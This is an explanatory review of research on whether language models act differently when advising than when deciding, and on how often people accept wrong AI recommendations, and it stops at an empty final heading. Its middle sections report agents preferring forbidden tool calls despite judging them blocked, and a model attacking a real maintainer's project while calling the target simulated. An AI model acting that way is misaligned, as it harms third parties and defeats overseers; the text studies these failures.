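When a model can escalate a dilemma to someone else, it may avoid choosing. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave six models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The models escalated between 68% and 100% of the cases. Escalating is reasonable when a hospital ethics question can wait, but there is no time to consult anyone before a crash.

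### Different models, different advice

Using a different model can change the outcome at least as much as moving a model from advising to deciding might. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* describes a test of eight models as advisers to managers on possible workplace misconduct. In the scenario, a colleague in a responsible job shows signs of impairment, and the manager can handle it informally or report it officially. The researchers varied the profession, the risk, the strength of the evidence and whether the manager had a formal duty to report.

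Mistral never recommended formal escalation, even when patients or airline passengers might be in danger, while Gemini moved quickly towards formal action as the risk increased. Stating a duty to report made little difference to the advice once the level of risk was clear.

The advice also depended on the model's settings. In one high-risk aviation case, switching Mistral to its thinking mode changed its advice from informal handling to immediate escalation. An experiment that used the standard mode for the adviser and the thinking mode for the decision-maker would show a reversal in that case, even if having the authority to decide had no effect.

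Models don't differ this much on every task. Pradhan and colleagues found that models behaved almost identically when told to argue for an assigned side, but differed when giving advice. In the rare-disease dilemmas, which model was answering had almost no overall association with the values it chose, though there were some sizeable differences. When one of the options was meant to avoid harming the patient, Qwen3-14B chose it 31% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 chose it 58%.

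If a hospital replaces its model and also changes who has the final say, it would need to test both models as adviser and as decision-maker on the same cases to separate the two effects. Employers face the same problem. In a 2025 Resume Builder survey cited by INSEAD Knowledge, about one in five managers who used AI to assess their staff let it make final decisions without human review.

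## Why a role might change a model's choice

Suppose the bank runs its matched pairs and confirms that the model wrongly refuses 4% of creditworthy applicants as decision-maker but wrongly recommends refusing 6% as adviser. The remedy depends on the cause. If the model is copying the caution of human advisers, a better prompt might be enough. If it makes more errors because an officer will check its work, adding a second officer could make things worse.

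A difference between roles may also come from the wording alone. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* gave nine models three dilemmas, each in five phrasings that kept every relevant fact the same. Changing only the phrasing shifted how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points.

### Copying human advisers

Language models learn from human writing, including medical leaflets, investment guides and advice columns. If people are more cautious when they advise than when they choose, a model asked to advise may copy that caution.

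Doctors make different choices for themselves than they recommend to patients. In 2011 Peter Ubel and colleagues asked American primary care doctors about two treatments for colon cancer, one of which gave a better chance of survival but could have unpleasant side effects. They randomly assigned each doctor to say either which treatment they would choose for themselves or which they would recommend to a patient. Of those choosing for themselves, 37.8% chose the treatment with the higher death rate, compared with 24.5% of those advising a patient. In a similar case about avian flu, the figures were 62.9% and 48.5%.

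*Advice versus choice* (Dana and Cain, 2015) reviews research on why people advise one thing and choose another. Advisers seem to weigh considerations differently. Laura Kray and Richard Gonzalez found in 1999 that advice tends to rest on a single important attribute, even when the people receiving it would weigh several equally. Somebody choosing a job might care as much about the work as about the salary, while a friend giving advice talks mostly about the salary. Advisers also have to consider their reputations, since people generally blame others more for losses than they credit them for gains. But advisers aren't always cautious. People encourage others to take social risks they wouldn't take themselves, such as asking somebody on a date.

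Part of the doctors' gap probably comes from whose life is at stake. Several models in the token game were likewise more cautious when they played for a human. Dana and Cain cite an analysis of 18 studies in which people with full authority took less risk for others than for themselves, almost entirely in cases where the other person could lose something. A matched pair would remove that part of the gap, so if models copy people, they should still be more cautious as advisers, but probably by less than the 13 points in the cancer case.

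There is little evidence that models copy how people's choices differ between deciding and advising. GPT-4o and Gemini recommended safer portfolios than human advisers did, but training to avoid harm could also explain this. As an investor, o4-mini gave less to a failing division that it had chosen itself, whereas people gave more. Social risks could better distinguish copying from a general habit of caution. A model that copies human advisers should favour more risk in inviting someone to dinner when it advises than when it decides, but less risk in medical treatment. A generally cautious model should favour caution in both cases. Researchers could have the model draft the invitation and either send it or leave it for the user to send.

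### Judging an action and choosing it

A model may also use partly separate internal processes to assess an action and to choose one. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B, whose internal workings researchers can inspect and alter.

Each scenario put the model in a simulated workspace with a task, some facts and a set of tools. In the cases that matter here, one tool call would work but would break a stated rule, for example about consent for the use of data. Chen and colleagues presented the same scenario in two ways. One prompt asked for a verdict on the forbidden call, ALLOW or BLOCK. The other asked for the next action, and the researchers calculated how strongly the model favoured the forbidden call over the alternatives:

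preference = score(forbidden call) − log Σ exp(score of each alternative)

A call's score is the average log probability that the model gives to the pieces of the call's text. No software ran the calls, so the score measures only the model's inclination to make them.

All three models sometimes gave the correct verdict, BLOCK, but still preferred the forbidden call. Perhaps they no longer tracked the rule when choosing an action instead of giving a verdict. To test this, the researchers used a *probe*. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and a probe is a simple formula that reads one property from them. The researchers fitted the probe while the models were giving verdicts, then applied it unchanged while the models were choosing actions.

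| Model | Correct verdict but forbidden call preferred (of 60 scenarios) | Probe's accuracy during action (AUROC) | Effect of steering the verdict, as a share of steering the action directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 16 | 0.875 | 2.1% |
| Gemma | 60 | 0.840 | 3.6%, in the wrong direction |
| Mistral | 35 | 0.756 | 1.0% |

AUROC is the chance that the probe correctly ranks a random forbidden case against a random permitted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The figures are slightly inflated because each comes from the model's best layer, but the probe clearly detected information about safety that was still present in the models.

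Chen and colleagues then tested whether that information controlled the choice. They used *steering*, adding a pattern to the model's internal numbers while it runs and watching how the output changes. One pattern reliably pushed the verdict towards BLOCK. When they added it while the model was choosing an action, it had only 1.0% to 3.6% of the effect of an equally strong pattern derived from the action choice itself. In Gemma, this small effect even favoured the forbidden call.

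In another test, a BLOCK verdict came before the model's choice of action in the same text. Steering the verdict still affected the choice no more than a random push of the same size did, so the separation wasn't just a result of using two prompts.

A written verdict worked much better. Putting BLOCK rather than ALLOW into the prompt just before the choice moved all three models away from the forbidden call by more than direct steering had in the main test. The bank might get safer actions by asking the model for a verdict first and inserting it into the next prompt. In this test, though, the researchers supplied the word themselves, and if a model wrongly answered ALLOW, inserting that verdict could make a bad action more likely.

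An adviser has to pick an action to recommend, much as a decision-maker picks one to take, whereas a model asked "Is this allowed?" only has to assess an action. If recommending relies on the same internal processes as acting, the adviser will recommend the forbidden call too, and the role will make no difference. If recommending relies more on the processes behind an assessment, the decision-maker will choose forbidden calls more often than the adviser recommends them. Researchers could test this by also asking the model what the user should do next and checking which of the two steering patterns changes the answer.

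### A model that called its own attack harmful

Much more capable models show a judgement–action gap too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person unconnected to the test. AISI reported no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

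During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue, using simulated tools that couldn't reach the internet, or asked it directly about the target and the limits of the task.

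With about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 facts, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, three models showed a clear gap. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it wrote more often that it might be in a test of its behaviour, so it might act differently elsewhere.

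Mythos 5 was a decision-maker while it worked, since nobody had to approve its steps. But the direct questions didn't make it an adviser, because they asked for an assessment rather than a recommended next step. They also drew attention to the harm, which nothing did while the models were working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. An adviser asked "What should we try next?" might overlook the harm just as easily. To compare the roles, researchers would have to stop the model at the same point and have it submit its next step for a person's approval.

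### What training rewards

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. They train *agents*, models that use tools to carry out tasks, partly on whether the agents complete the task. Training can therefore reward advice for pleasing the reader and actions for completing the task.

These incentives don't imply that one role will always be stricter. An adviser that has learned to seek good ratings may recommend refusing the electrician if the officer seems inclined to refuse. If the software sets a five o'clock deadline, a decision-maker that has learned to finish tasks may refuse or approve without asking for a missing payslip.

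The donation experiment fits the prediction about advice, since ChatGPT-5.5 suggested far smaller gifts to people who had already mentioned a modest one. In a more controlled example, *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence couldn't show that one caused the other. For example, a company might find that teams using an AI tool sell more, but only because the best teams adopted it first.

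The models held back from a causal conclusion in 91.7% to 100% of their replies when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but in 6.7% to 18.3% when it called for practical advice. Only one of the 200 replies to requests for a recommendation or a rationale held back, so nearly all the cautious practical replies were among the other 40. A follow-up asking the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" raised the rate of holding back to between 71.4% and 100%.

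The follow-up more or less names the missing consideration, so it shows that the models could produce the caveat, not that they had weighed it earlier. Mythos 5 similarly ignored the issue during its task, then answered a direct question about it correctly. Okumura suspects that training for helpfulness suppresses the caution, but the experiment didn't compare models with different training, and a human consultant who has to write a recommendation may drop the same caveat. Neither condition let the model act, so the drop is a difference between two kinds of request and not a role effect. It does suggest that a model won't necessarily be more careful as an adviser than as a decision-maker.

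AISI's work is relevant to whether the reward for finishing tasks affects a model's choices. In 100 simulated security challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. When it didn't, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Claude Opus 5 tried in 1% of runs. When it didn't, its reasoning was mostly about the harm or the limits of the task.

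One reason Mythos 5 often gave for thinking its target was simulated was that the maintainer seemed to be an AI agent. It inferred this from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, which many human programmers keep. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to go on. They suspect that training favoured completing the task, but they call their evidence indirect because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. A developer could test the idea by training two copies of a model with different rewards for completion and comparing how much each copy's choices change with its role.

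### What developers ask for

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, Anthropic in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Both companies ask their models to be honest with users and to respect users' right to make their own decisions. For autonomous work, Anthropic asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, because that is when waiting for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay, and OpenAI asks its models to stay within an agreed scope and limit side effects.

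A model that followed these instructions would be more cautious when deciding than when advising, at least where a mistake is hard to undo. A reward for finishing the task encourages it to be less cautious. The constitution also warns Claude against concluding too readily that a situation isn't real, but Mythos 5 still made that mistake, so a written instruction doesn't determine which influence will be stronger.

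Some differences between roles may be deliberate. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from a research organisation, proposes text for documents that set out how a model should behave. It describes the model as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". Under the proposal, the model should say when it disagrees with a user but generally help anyway, because the decision belongs to the user.

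Suppose the model recommends refusing the electrician, the officer decides to approve her, and the model drafts the approval letter. Its recommendation hasn't changed, but a researcher who counted the letter as the model's choice would record a reversal. Researchers therefore have to record the recommendation before the officer responds.

### Expecting somebody to check

A model told "a loan officer will review your answer" may take less care over that answer. None of the experiments described so far isolates this effect, so it remains a hypothesis. But even a perfectly careful model could have a reason to change its recommendation if the officer is better at catching one kind of mistake than another.

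Say that approving somebody who won't repay costs four times as much as refusing somebody who would. If p is the chance that the applicant won't repay, a model that minimises the expected cost should refuse when

4 × p > 1 × (1 − p), which means p > 20%

Now suppose an officer will reverse half of the wrongful refusals but won't recheck approvals. A wrongful refusal then costs only half as much on average, and the model should recommend refusal when

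4 × p > 0.5 × (1 − p), which means p > 11.1%

The electrician's 12% risk falls between the two thresholds, so the model would approve her loan as decision-maker but recommend refusing it as adviser, while being equally careful in both roles. If the officer caught both kinds of mistake equally often, the threshold would stay at 20%. If the officer actually accepts every recommendation without reading it, the model's adjustment produces more wrongful refusals.

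A model could also be more careful if it expects someone to check its answer. Dana and Cain report that accountability makes people think harder. For example, people favour attractive recipients when they choose who should receive charity, but not when they advise somebody else. Accountability also makes people more averse to losses and more inclined to leave things as they are, so an accountable adviser may make fewer careless mistakes but still be too timid.

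The bank could separate the effect of review from the effect of authority with three versions of the prompt. In the first, the model's answer takes effect and nobody reviews it. In the second, it takes effect and an auditor reviews it the following week. In the third, an officer must review and approve it before it takes effect. The first two versions differ only in whether the prompt mentions a review. The last two both mention one, but only the officer can stop the decision.

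The bank could also plant a mistake in each file, such as a debt the applicant has already paid off, and ask the model to list any errors. If the model misses more of these mistakes when told its work will be reviewed, it is checking less carefully. If it finds just as many but recommends more refusals, its threshold for refusal has probably dropped.

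## How often people accept a wrong recommendation

The loan officer can stop a wrongful refusal, whatever led the model to recommend it. The *acceptance rate* is the share of harmful recommendations that the person approves. The *catch rate* is the share that the person stops, so the two add up to 100%. In the bank example, the officer corrected 15 of 60 wrongful refusals, so the catch rate was 25% and the acceptance rate was 75%.

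Researchers usually study this by giving people recommendations that the researchers know are wrong. The AI system is an adviser in all of these experiments, and the experimenters often write its advice, so the results describe only how people respond to advice. The experiments also test one judgement at a time, which differs from approving a coding agent's commands for hours.

### Doctors with errors planted in their advice

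*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could use or ignore diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o, and could also consult their usual references. Half of the doctors got ChatGPT's unaltered answers, while the other half got answers with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

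Three physicians graded the work without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

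These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the second group's cases contained none. If those doctors matched the first group's 90.5% on the cases without errors, they scored only about 62% on the cases with errors, since their overall average was 76.1%. The drop was probably steeper among doctors who read the wrong advice, because some never saw it: NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

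The trial's design can't support its conclusion that automation bias caused the whole fall. Both groups had access to ChatGPT's recommendations and no third group worked without them, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from bad advice misleading one group and how much from good advice helping the other. A doctor who spotted a planted error but couldn't work out the right diagnosis would also have widened the gap.

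Good advice doesn't always help doctors much, though. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on similar cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Some doctors may have rejected good answers, and others may not have asked the questions needed to get them.

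Evidence from real clinics is thinner. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments wholesale. A program that used the doctors' notes to predict whether they'd had the chatbot's help did little better than chance. This is some evidence against routine copying, but it doesn't measure how often doctors caught the chatbot's errors. Nobody planted errors, and a doctor who accepted one bad suggestion a month would probably leave no detectable pattern in the notes.

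### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had to judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds with part of the aircraft hidden. In each round, a cadet gave an answer, usually saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change the answer. About half the recommendations were wrong.

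The comparison group was 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from an earlier nine-country survey that used the same task. The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where anyone who looked carefully could check the answer.

The paper gives two pairs of figures for how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. The main table has 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians, while the adjusted estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%. The pairs differ mostly because the researchers used different denominators.

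| Trials counted | Cadets who switched to the wrong answer | Civilians who switched to the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Only rounds with wrong AI advice (about half) | 20 of about 258 (7.8%) | 143 of about 796 (18.0%) |
| Only rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |

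The adjusted figures are the right ones to use because people can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong. With or without the adjustment, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This number is almost certainly too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their counts don't fit that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, we would expect

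236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

rounds with AI advice of any kind. The table has 516. Since the advice was right half the time at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those rounds, however skilled the cadets were.

So the analysis apparently included cadets who gave the right answer, got the same answer from the AI, and kept it. Because they didn't switch, the scoring counted them as rejecting correct advice. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. At that rate, about 199 of the roughly 258 rounds with correct advice would have needed no change, so only about 30 of the 229 supposed rejections would be real. That is still around half of the rounds where correct advice contradicted a wrong answer. The estimate is rough, partly because the practice pictures were easier, but it suggests that some aversion remains after the correction.

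The same problem affects the reassuring result. A cadet who misidentifies an aircraft and then gets wrong advice that agrees doesn't switch answers, so isn't counted as following the advice. But if the cadet were signing off on a strike, they would approve the wrong recommendation. If cadets were as accurate as in practice (77%), their first answer would have been wrong in about 59 of the 258 rounds with wrong advice. Adding the 20 switches gives 79 wrong final answers, or about 31%. The 8.3% is therefore an estimate of how often the AI changed a cadet's mind for the worse. The rate at which cadets ended up agreeing with wrong advice, which is what matters for sign-off, was probably several times higher.

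It isn't clear why the cadets did better than the civilians. The civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right, about what they would have got by guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. The adjusted estimates do account for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. But the civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the groups differed in many ways besides military training. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the training made the difference.

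The paper also reports that the cadets switched answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6% when the adviser was described as still in training. The comparable civilians barely distinguished between the two. The paper treats the cadets' response as good calibration, which it would be in ordinary life, but in the experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the one still in training.

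The civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults. It found that a little familiarity with AI may increase reliance on it. The estimated chance of switching answers on the AI's advice was 19% for people with the least familiarity, 29% in the middle of the scale, and 22% for the most familiar. People who did well when practising the task also switched less. These figures combine switches to right and wrong answers, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

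### Which mistakes people notice

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of mistake, whereas the aircraft task had only one. The researchers asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure for a particular year and category of emissions, and marked each suggestion as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the wrong suggestions to resemble errors that language models had made on such tables.

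| What was wrong with the suggested figure | Catch rate |
| --- | --- |
| Digits mixed up or invented | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure | 31% |

The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, but people accepted more than two-thirds of the errors that they needed to understand those rules to catch. They also rejected good suggestions because they didn't understand the rules. For example, a figure for the phone maker BlackBerry was correct under a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, but only 21% of people handled it properly.

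A loan officer would probably show a similar pattern, catching wrong figures more often than misapplied rules. If the model writes that the electrician earns €84,000 and her tax return shows €48,000, the officer only has to compare two numbers. If the model has applied the bank's rule for salaried employees to a self-employed applicant, the recommendation can be wrong even when every number in the summary is right. A single catch rate for both kinds of error would hide this difference.

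Beck and colleagues also made disagreeing more work for half of the participants, who had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one of the AI's figures as wrong. This group marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. The paper's summary emphasises the missed errors. The group's overall accuracy was slightly higher than that of the other participants, at 68% against 66%, but a fuller statistical model found no difference in accuracy. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to disagree, whether or not the AI was right.

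Many workplaces create the same imbalance without meaning to. If the bank's officer can approve a refusal with one click but has to write a paragraph to overrule it, the officer saves time by agreeing. Asking for a sentence of reasons in both cases would remove some of that incentive, but it would also slow down every approval.

Neither motivation nor time explained much about why people accepted wrong suggestions. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was small and hard to win. People also spent about as long on screens with wrong suggestions as on screens with correct ones.

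Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who were sceptical of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall. But they also rejected more correct suggestions, and the experiment favoured rejection unusually strongly because four of the seven suggestions used to score people were wrong. The result is therefore not a strong reason to put sceptics in charge of sign-off.

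Suppose a sceptical officer catches 80% of wrong recommendations and overrules 20% of right ones, while a trusting officer catches 60% and overrules 5%. If four in seven recommendations are wrong, the sceptical officer makes the right call 80% of the time and the trusting officer 75%. If only one in twenty is wrong, the sceptical officer is right 80% of the time and the trusting officer 93%. In that second case, the sceptical officer is the better choice only if missing a wrong recommendation does much more harm than overruling a right one.

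### Trust in a system that is usually right

Most systems that organisations use are right far more often than three times in seven, which could make their mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect of wrong advice can be when a system has started well. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for suspected breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3%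 to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much that good start contributed. Beck and colleagues did test this, by making the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong. It made no meaningful difference to how people handled the remaining seven. Three suggestions may be too few to change people's trust, or people may have judged each table on its own because all the evidence was on the screen.

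### Reviewers who know less than the model

An officer can catch a miscounted debt by reading the file, but reviewing a model is harder when it knows more about the subject than the reviewer does. Researchers call methods for this problem *scalable oversight*. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple methods in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, such as that the model is probably right.

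In their first study, 192 participants answered difficult questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". All of them could discuss the questions with the model, but half first had to read its arguments for both answers. Reading both arguments improved accuracy on questions that the model got wrong, but not overall, possibly because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions and because a good argument for the wrong answer can mislead people.

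Somebody who knew nothing about the subject could score 75% by always agreeing with GPT-4. This wouldn't be automation bias as defined earlier, since the model's accuracy warrants the reliance, but the person's catch rate would be zero. An organisation that needs a person to stop the model's errors therefore has to ask whether that person knows anything the model doesn't, as well as whether they trust it too much.

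In the second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched the questions online. Some also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. So a reviewer who has researched a recommendation may be more likely to approve a mistake, and more confident in that decision.

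Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, perhaps because harder questions lead to longer conversations. But the pattern also fits a strategy of answering what you know and deferring to the model on the rest, which would raise scores even if nobody learned to spot the model's errors. That strategy becomes less useful as models become able to answer nearly every question their reviewers can.

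### Whether explanations help

A model's explanation of its recommendation might help a person find a flaw in it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone, and three groups got advice from GPT-4 in different formats, with its mistakes left in.

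| Format of the advice | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |

The middle column shows cases where the explanation was also correct, and the last column shows cases where it was also wrong. "Followed" means the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 (or its first diagnosis, when it listed five), so it includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided.

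Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, 12.2 points ahead of those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors. The table doesn't really support that, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with almost no explanation. The list of five was the clear outlier, and the paper suggests it may have made doctors feel that the options were complete.

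The groups in that comparison didn't see the same set of mistakes, because GPT-4's accuracy varied with the format, from 65% for the first diagnosis on the list to 80% with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for the difference in accuracy, but it had no significant effect on cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format.

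Explanations didn't clearly help clinicians resist wrong AI advice in two other medical studies. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on an experiment in which clinicians were 61.7% accurate with systematically biased AI predictions and 63.9% accurate when the predictions came with explanations, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases, but biased answers removed much of the gain. Adding the model's reasoning didn't restore it. An explanation comes from the same system as the mistake and may make the mistake more convincing.

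### Answering before seeing the advice

Unlike the radiologists, the West Point cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. This is one reason the cadets' 8.3% and the 30% from the hospital cases aren't directly comparable. If we count every wrong final answer, the cadets' rate was probably also around 30%.

An officer who answers first can compare that answer with the recommendation, and a disagreement is a useful warning. Answering first may also make people stick to their answer when they shouldn't. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had minimal benefit afterwards. If that holds for language models, answering first would protect against bad advice partly by weakening the effect of all advice.

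None of the experiments described here planted errors while randomly varying whether people judged a case before or after seeing the recommendation, so the size of this trade-off is unknown. The bank could run that test with its own officers. It would need to count the wrongful refusals they stop, the good recommendations they reject and the extra minutes they spend, since an officer who judges every file alone first saves no reading time by using the model.

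### Advice that pays

In all of these experiments, people had no reason to want the wrong answer. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) gave people a financial reason to want it. Their 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, and a higher reported number could earn them more, up to £3 for a six. Most first read advice that encouraged them either to report honestly or to inflate the number. The advice was written by a person or by GPT-J, an early open language model.

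| Advice (source not disclosed) | Average reported roll |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.98 |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.00 |
| AI advice to be dishonest | 4.59 |
| Human advice to be dishonest | 4.58 |

Honest reports would average 3.5, so people lied somewhat even without advice. Advice to be dishonest made them lie more, while advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Telling people that the dishonest advice came from an AI made no difference, and their reports averaged 4.61.

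The dishonest advice was also the profitable advice, so this result doesn't show that people are generally more open to bad advice than good. The dishonest advice may have worked by giving people an excuse, since those who read it rated lying as more common and more justifiable. In the charity lottery, by contrast, ChatGPT-5.5's advice had no clear effect on donations, but there the model mostly affirmed what people already intended.

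The incentives of the person who signs off on a recommendation therefore matter. A loan officer who earns commission on new loans may check a recommended refusal closely for flaws but accept a recommended approval with little scrutiny. Labelling the recommendation as AI-generated, a common transparency rule, would probably not prevent this.

### Training and testing the person who signs off

There is only weak evidence that training helps people reject wrong recommendations. The Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of training and still did much worse with flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether they would have done even worse without it. The cadets' results are more hopeful but could have other causes.

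Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. For the electrician's loan, such a design could require the officer to open the bank's confirmation of payment before the "approve" button works. This requirement adds work only where the recommendation depends on a fact that somebody can check.

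The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists other proposals, including making people more accountable for their decisions, teaching them how to use AI well, and running "reliance drills" to test whether employees depend on it too much. It cautions that people often delegate to AI because it is convenient, so forcing them to do the work themselves removes some of the benefit. Research on human advisers suggests that accountability can also make people more timid.

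In a drill, the bank would add recommendations with known errors to the officer's normal queue and, before any letter reached a customer, cancel those the officer accepted. The choice of errors would largely determine the result. If officers resembled Beck and colleagues' participants, they would catch about 80% of the errors in a drill made up of mistyped figures, but about 30% in one made up of misapplied lending rules. The drill should therefore use the kinds of mistakes the model makes, in roughly the same proportions.

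The test would also have to be long. At one planted error in every 100 files, 20 errors would take 2,000 files. Even then, if the officer caught 12 of the 20, the measured catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Planting errors more densely would give a quicker answer, but it could make the officer more watchful.

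## Approving many recommendations in a row

Most of the experiments on wrong advice gave each person twenty cases or fewer. A loan officer could review 300 in a four-hour morning, which leaves 48 seconds for each. An officer who would have found the electrician's confirmation of payment if that file had come first may not look for it when the file comes 240th.

Tiredness is one reason an officer may approve recommendations without reading them, and a break should help with that. Habit may be harder to fix, because it comes from the repetition itself. After 200 similar screens that all needed the same click, the officer may click before reading. Computer security researchers studied this long before language models. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that few people read or understood the permission screens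 shown when they installed software, and that people tended to accept consent notices that looked like familiar boilerplate.

Skimming can also be a reasonable response to a long run of safe items. Suppose a programmer approves 200 commands a day and needs 15 seconds to read each one properly, which takes 50 minutes a day. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, the programmer will see one every 50 working days on average, after about 42 hours of reading. Whether that reading is worth the time depends on what the command would destroy. An organisation that relies on sign-off to stop rare disasters is asking reviewers to stay vigilant when they will rarely benefit from it themselves.

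### Permission prompts in coding agents

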